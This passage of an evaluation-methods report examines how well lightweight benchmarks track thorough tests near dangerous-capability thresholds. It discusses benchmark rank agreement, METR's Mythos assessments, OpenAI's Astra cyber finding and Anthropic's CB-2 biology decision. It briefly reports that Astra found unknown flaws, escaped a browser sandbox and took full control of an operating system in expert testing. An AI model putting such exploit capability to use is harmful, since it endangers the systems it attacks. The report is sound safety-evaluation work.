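None of the three trials gave the same people both a written test and a laboratory task. Without such data, evaluators can't check for measurement invariance or learn whether the people who write the best plans also do the best laboratory work. Researchers could include a written test in a larger trial and separate planning from manual work, using safe tasks like those in the existing trials.

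| Experiment | If written tests overstate AI's help | If the trial was too small | If hands-on skill is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the trial with ten times as many people | Little benefit from AI | Clear benefit | Little benefit |
| Have a skilled technician carry out the novices' plans | Plans made with AI work no more often than others | They work more often | They work more often |
| Give novices a plan that experts have checked | Many finish | No clear prediction | Few finish |

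More than one explanation may be true, and the explanations may differ between tasks. To find out whether the models were too old, researchers would need to test old and new models in the same trial. If they compared a new trial only with the one from 2025, better participants or better training could look like progress in AI.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet. Active Site has committed to repeating its method, and Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

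Righetti puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, between his figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Time is a greater obstacle, because the trial took four people more than a year. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the written tests that developers use in between. If each group used a different model, evaluators could also start to measure how much laboratory success rises with a model's written score, which they need to know before they can set a tolerance between the two. The 2025 trial can't show this, because participants switched freely between models.

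Righetti's proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. They can't do that for copies of an open-weight model like Beam that people have already downloaded, so for those models the laboratory evidence would have to come before release.

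## Can a lightweight test stand in for a thorough one near a threshold?

If laboratory trials run only twice a year, as Righetti proposes, developers will depend on lightweight tests between trials. Those tests may rank models well without showing which side of a threshold a particular model is on. Close to a threshold, their agreement with thorough tests drops sharply, and in two recent decisions OpenAI and Anthropic relied heavily on expert assessments instead.

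### How well do benchmarks agree?

Researchers often measure agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares models in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

*Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that the share of pairs both benchmarks rank the same way is (1 + τ) / 2. A τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on 50%, which is no better than chance.

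*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. The models tested are now obsolete, but the statistical problems don't depend on their age. One problem is that a benchmark can pass or fail depending on the reference chosen. AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Researchers regard Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench as suitable references for the same abilities, yet with a cut-off of 0.7, AlpacaEval would pass against Chatbot Arena and fail against MT-Bench.

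The number of models matters too. When Perlitz and colleagues drew small random sets of models, the standard deviation of τ approached 0.25. The τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models. Comparisons with very few models are still common. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four outside benchmarks and found τ values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. Even the highest is weak evidence, because two random rankings of five models have a 12% chance of agreeing at least that well. The paper rightly calls its values "descriptive rather than significant".

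Researchers also disagree about the cut-off. Perlitz and colleagues cite one study that required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, and another that required 0.7 for rank correlations alone. But in Perlitz and colleagues' data, score correlations were about 0.2 higher than rank correlations (τ) for the same pair of benchmarks. Two benchmarks with a τ of 0.70 would typically have a score correlation of about 0.81, so a cut-off of 0.8 would accept them on score correlation but reject them on rank correlation.

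One proposal is to compare a new benchmark with the average ranking from several established ones. The new benchmark counts as agreeing if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. The recommended sample is at least ten models, chosen at random. Together, these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. But the cut-off has the same weakness as the first view, because it depends on how well existing methods agree. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks will pass, however poor the overall agreement is.

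*SHELF* (2026), a test of models that sort and search library records, set a fixed agreement tolerance before running three of its four tasks. It required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a lower confidence limit above zero, on at least three tasks and against each of two reference collections. Setting the tolerance in advance was good practice, but the tolerance is loose. If scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.6 means the two tests order about 29% of pairs differently.

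Evaluators should also check the most agreement a short test could achieve. *BenchBrowser* (2026) does this by drawing small samples of questions from the full test and comparing their rankings with the full ranking. If a 100-question sample reaches a τ of only 0.75 with the full test, evaluators can't reasonably demand 0.9 from a different 100-question test. But if the sample reaches 0.9 and the lightweight test only 0.5, the lightweight test's length explains little of the disagreement. *BenchBrowser* found this second kind of gap for the questions it was checking.

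### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks disagree partly because models have had unequal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models directly, the average τ was 0.52, meaning two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models the same way. The rankings became much more consistent when they first trained every model on material for the benchmark being used.

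*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result on three mathematics benchmarks after applying reinforcement learning (training by reward) during the test, without separate training data. When two of the benchmarks already ranked models consistently, the method preserved that agreement.

These results suggest that a lightweight test may partly measure how familiar a model is with the type of question. Preparing the models equally could make the ranking fairer, but that preparation is a form of elicitation, so the test would be less lightweight. A consistent ranking also doesn't show where a threshold lies, as autograder P showed.

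### Why agreement falls near the threshold

Evaluators usually validate a test on models of very different strength, but the models near a threshold tend to be the few strongest, with similar scores. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmark rankings agreed less for models adjacent in rank than for the same number of randomly chosen models, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

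An invented example shows why. Suppose models' scores on a thorough test have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the lightweight test's scores scatter around them with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between the two tests is:

20 / √(20² + 10²) = 0.89

Now take only the leading models, whose thorough scores have a standard deviation of 5 points:

5 / √(5² + 10²) = 0.45

The lightweight test is just as accurate for the leading models as for the others, but the real differences between the leaders are smaller than the test's errors. If the scores are normally distributed, the lightweight and thorough tests rank 85% of pairs in the same order across the whole field, but only 65% of pairs among the leaders.

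The same errors are more likely to change a decision when a model's thorough score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a model whose thorough score is 20 has about a 0.1% chance of scoring 50 or more on the lightweight test, compared with 31% for a model whose thorough score is 45.

Comparing a new model with a reference model already known to be below the threshold doesn't avoid the problem. The difference between two lightweight scores contains the errors of both, so here it has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the evaluators had no prior expectation about how the two models compare, a new model that scores 5 points below the reference still has about a 36% chance of being more capable.

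### When a quick test cannot set an upper limit

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on a deliberately minimal set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit. To do so by testing alone, it would have needed more hard tasks.

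METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the trend from earlier models, Anthropic supplied some further evidence, and the model made poor choices on an open-ended research task. The test contributed to the judgement but could not settle it.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks for the next version, Mythos 5.1, but METR also used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and its own tests over ten business days. Benchmarks that mostly measure well-defined tasks could agree closely with each other and still miss weaknesses in open-ended work. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 in September, it found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought full automation was unlikely,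 though it remained uncertain.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra went from suspicion to finding in less than a month. In its statement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and assessments by experts, but didn't name a test, give a score or say how many experts took part.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. Neither condition includes a number, so even with a perfectly accurate test, people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

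OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, which put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was safe. If it had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, the same uncertain evidence would have justified carrying on as before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it now monitored all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If the alarm had been false, that extra computation would have been part of what was wasted, so the estimate could help a developer decide how wide a guard band to use.

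"Cannot rule out" is an incomplete rule, though, because nobody can rule out a capability with certainty. OpenAI must have had some idea of how much doubt was acceptable, but the August statement doesn't explain what evidence was enough to keep GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level and would have kept Astra there too.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score couldn't show the limit of Astra's ability, and OpenAI was also concerned that test material might have been in the training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6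 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

With only twenty questions, a 70% success rate would have a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points. But the decision did not depend on that margin, because OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

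OpenAI stated no tolerance at any stage. It replaced the doubtful benchmark, then gave experts a task much closer to the definition of Critical. All the published results supported the same conclusion, so it had no conflict to resolve. It still had to judge whether success against one browser and one operating system was enough evidence about "many" systems.

The other rules would probably have led to the same finding in September. The first view adds little here, since a working attack doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Supporters of the second view could have objected that OpenAI compared the old and new benchmarks without setting a limit in advance, but that wouldn't have undermined the expert results. On the fifth view, a credible demonstration is enough, even if weaker tests had missed the ability.

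The third and fourth views would have differed in August. Someone who applied the third view strictly might have refused to draw any conclusion until OpenAI had shown that its tests measured the ability in the definition. Without a separate rule for what to do in the meantime, development could have continued for three more weeks under weaker security. The fourth view supports what OpenAI did, provided OpenAI considered missing a Critical capability much worse than a few weeks' delay.

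### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The decision concerned CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, describes the question as whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 could not.

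Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main results from an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths:

| Measure | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of the reports, scored by graders | No report so far above 3 out of 10 | Below the threshold |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Growing capability |
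| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 | Large benefit |
| Quality of the model's judgement | "Subtle yet pervasive failures" | Below the threshold |

The model saved almost 80% more time than Opus 5.5, whose system card had appeared seven weeks earlier, but the best plans were still poor. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but badly calibrated about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. In its conclusion, Anthropic gave more weight to these weaknesses than to the time saved.

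That choice is sensible if the threshold is about replacing rare expertise, because a team can work much faster and still produce a plan that fails. The estimates of time saved are also weak evidence, because graders had to imagine the same work without the model and participants judged their own benefit with no control group.

But none of these results had a tolerance or a stated cut-off. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He says such borderline assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

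On the third view, Anthropic had no conflict to resolve, since speed and scientific judgement are different abilities. It would only have to show that feasibility scores measure the ability that matters for CB-2. The first view would require comparing the graders with each other. If two experts often differed by 3 points on the same report, a maximum of 3 out of 10 would be less reassuring. The second view would have required Anthropic to choose the cut-off before the exercise. That would answer Mowshowitz's question but might not change the result.

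The fifth view is the most likely to have changed the decision, at least temporarily. The teams reported significant operational problems, which according to the card came from particular products and tools and not necessarily from the model's capability. A determined group might fix such problems, so the low feasibility scores are not a safe upper limit. Anthropic would have had to correct the problems and repeat the exercise before using the scores to clear the model, though it might well have reached the same conclusion.

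The fourth view could also have led to a different answer, depending on how harmful each kind of error would be. Even if 16 people had each made an independent attempt and none had produced a workable plan, the true success rate could be as high as 17%. The participants worked in teams, so there were fewer attempts and the rate could be higher still. Someone who considered a missed CB-2 capability a thousand times as bad as a false alarm could not clear the model on the feasibility scores alone and would need other evidence, such as the consistent pattern of errors in judgement.

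### Few experts and a changing reference

The earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 had similar problems. The *Review* agrees that the model was probably below CB-2, but finds that the conclusion depended heavily on time-consuming, subjective assessments. Some of these may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Automated tests were not an adequate substitute. In one test, models had to analyse and design RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (about $50 at Anthropic's prices). The *Review* estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources. A low score may therefore reflect too little elicitation. The *Review* also notes that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and that no outside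 group appeared to have checked the biology decision before release.

Anthropic also decided partly by comparing models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the biology and chemistry evaluations. The model also hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The summary of the decision gives no figure for "modestly". Checking for specific weaknesses is more informative than comparing average scores, but modest differences between successive models could still add up, as in the drift under the Code of Practice.

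The threshold can also change between models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anyone comparing decisions from before and after that update has to check whether the same threshold applied to each model.

A wrong decision near CB-2 matters less if the safeguards don't depend entirely on it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. The article proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has removed. Evaluators would then make several smaller judgements instead of one, and an error in any of them would matter less.

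### A number close to the line

For AI research, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 far from replacing its researchers partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

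If the threshold is 2, the best estimate is just below it, but the range extends well above it. A developer that compares only the best estimate with the threshold would conclude that the model had not crossed it, but one that has to rule out a factor of 2 could not do so with this evidence.
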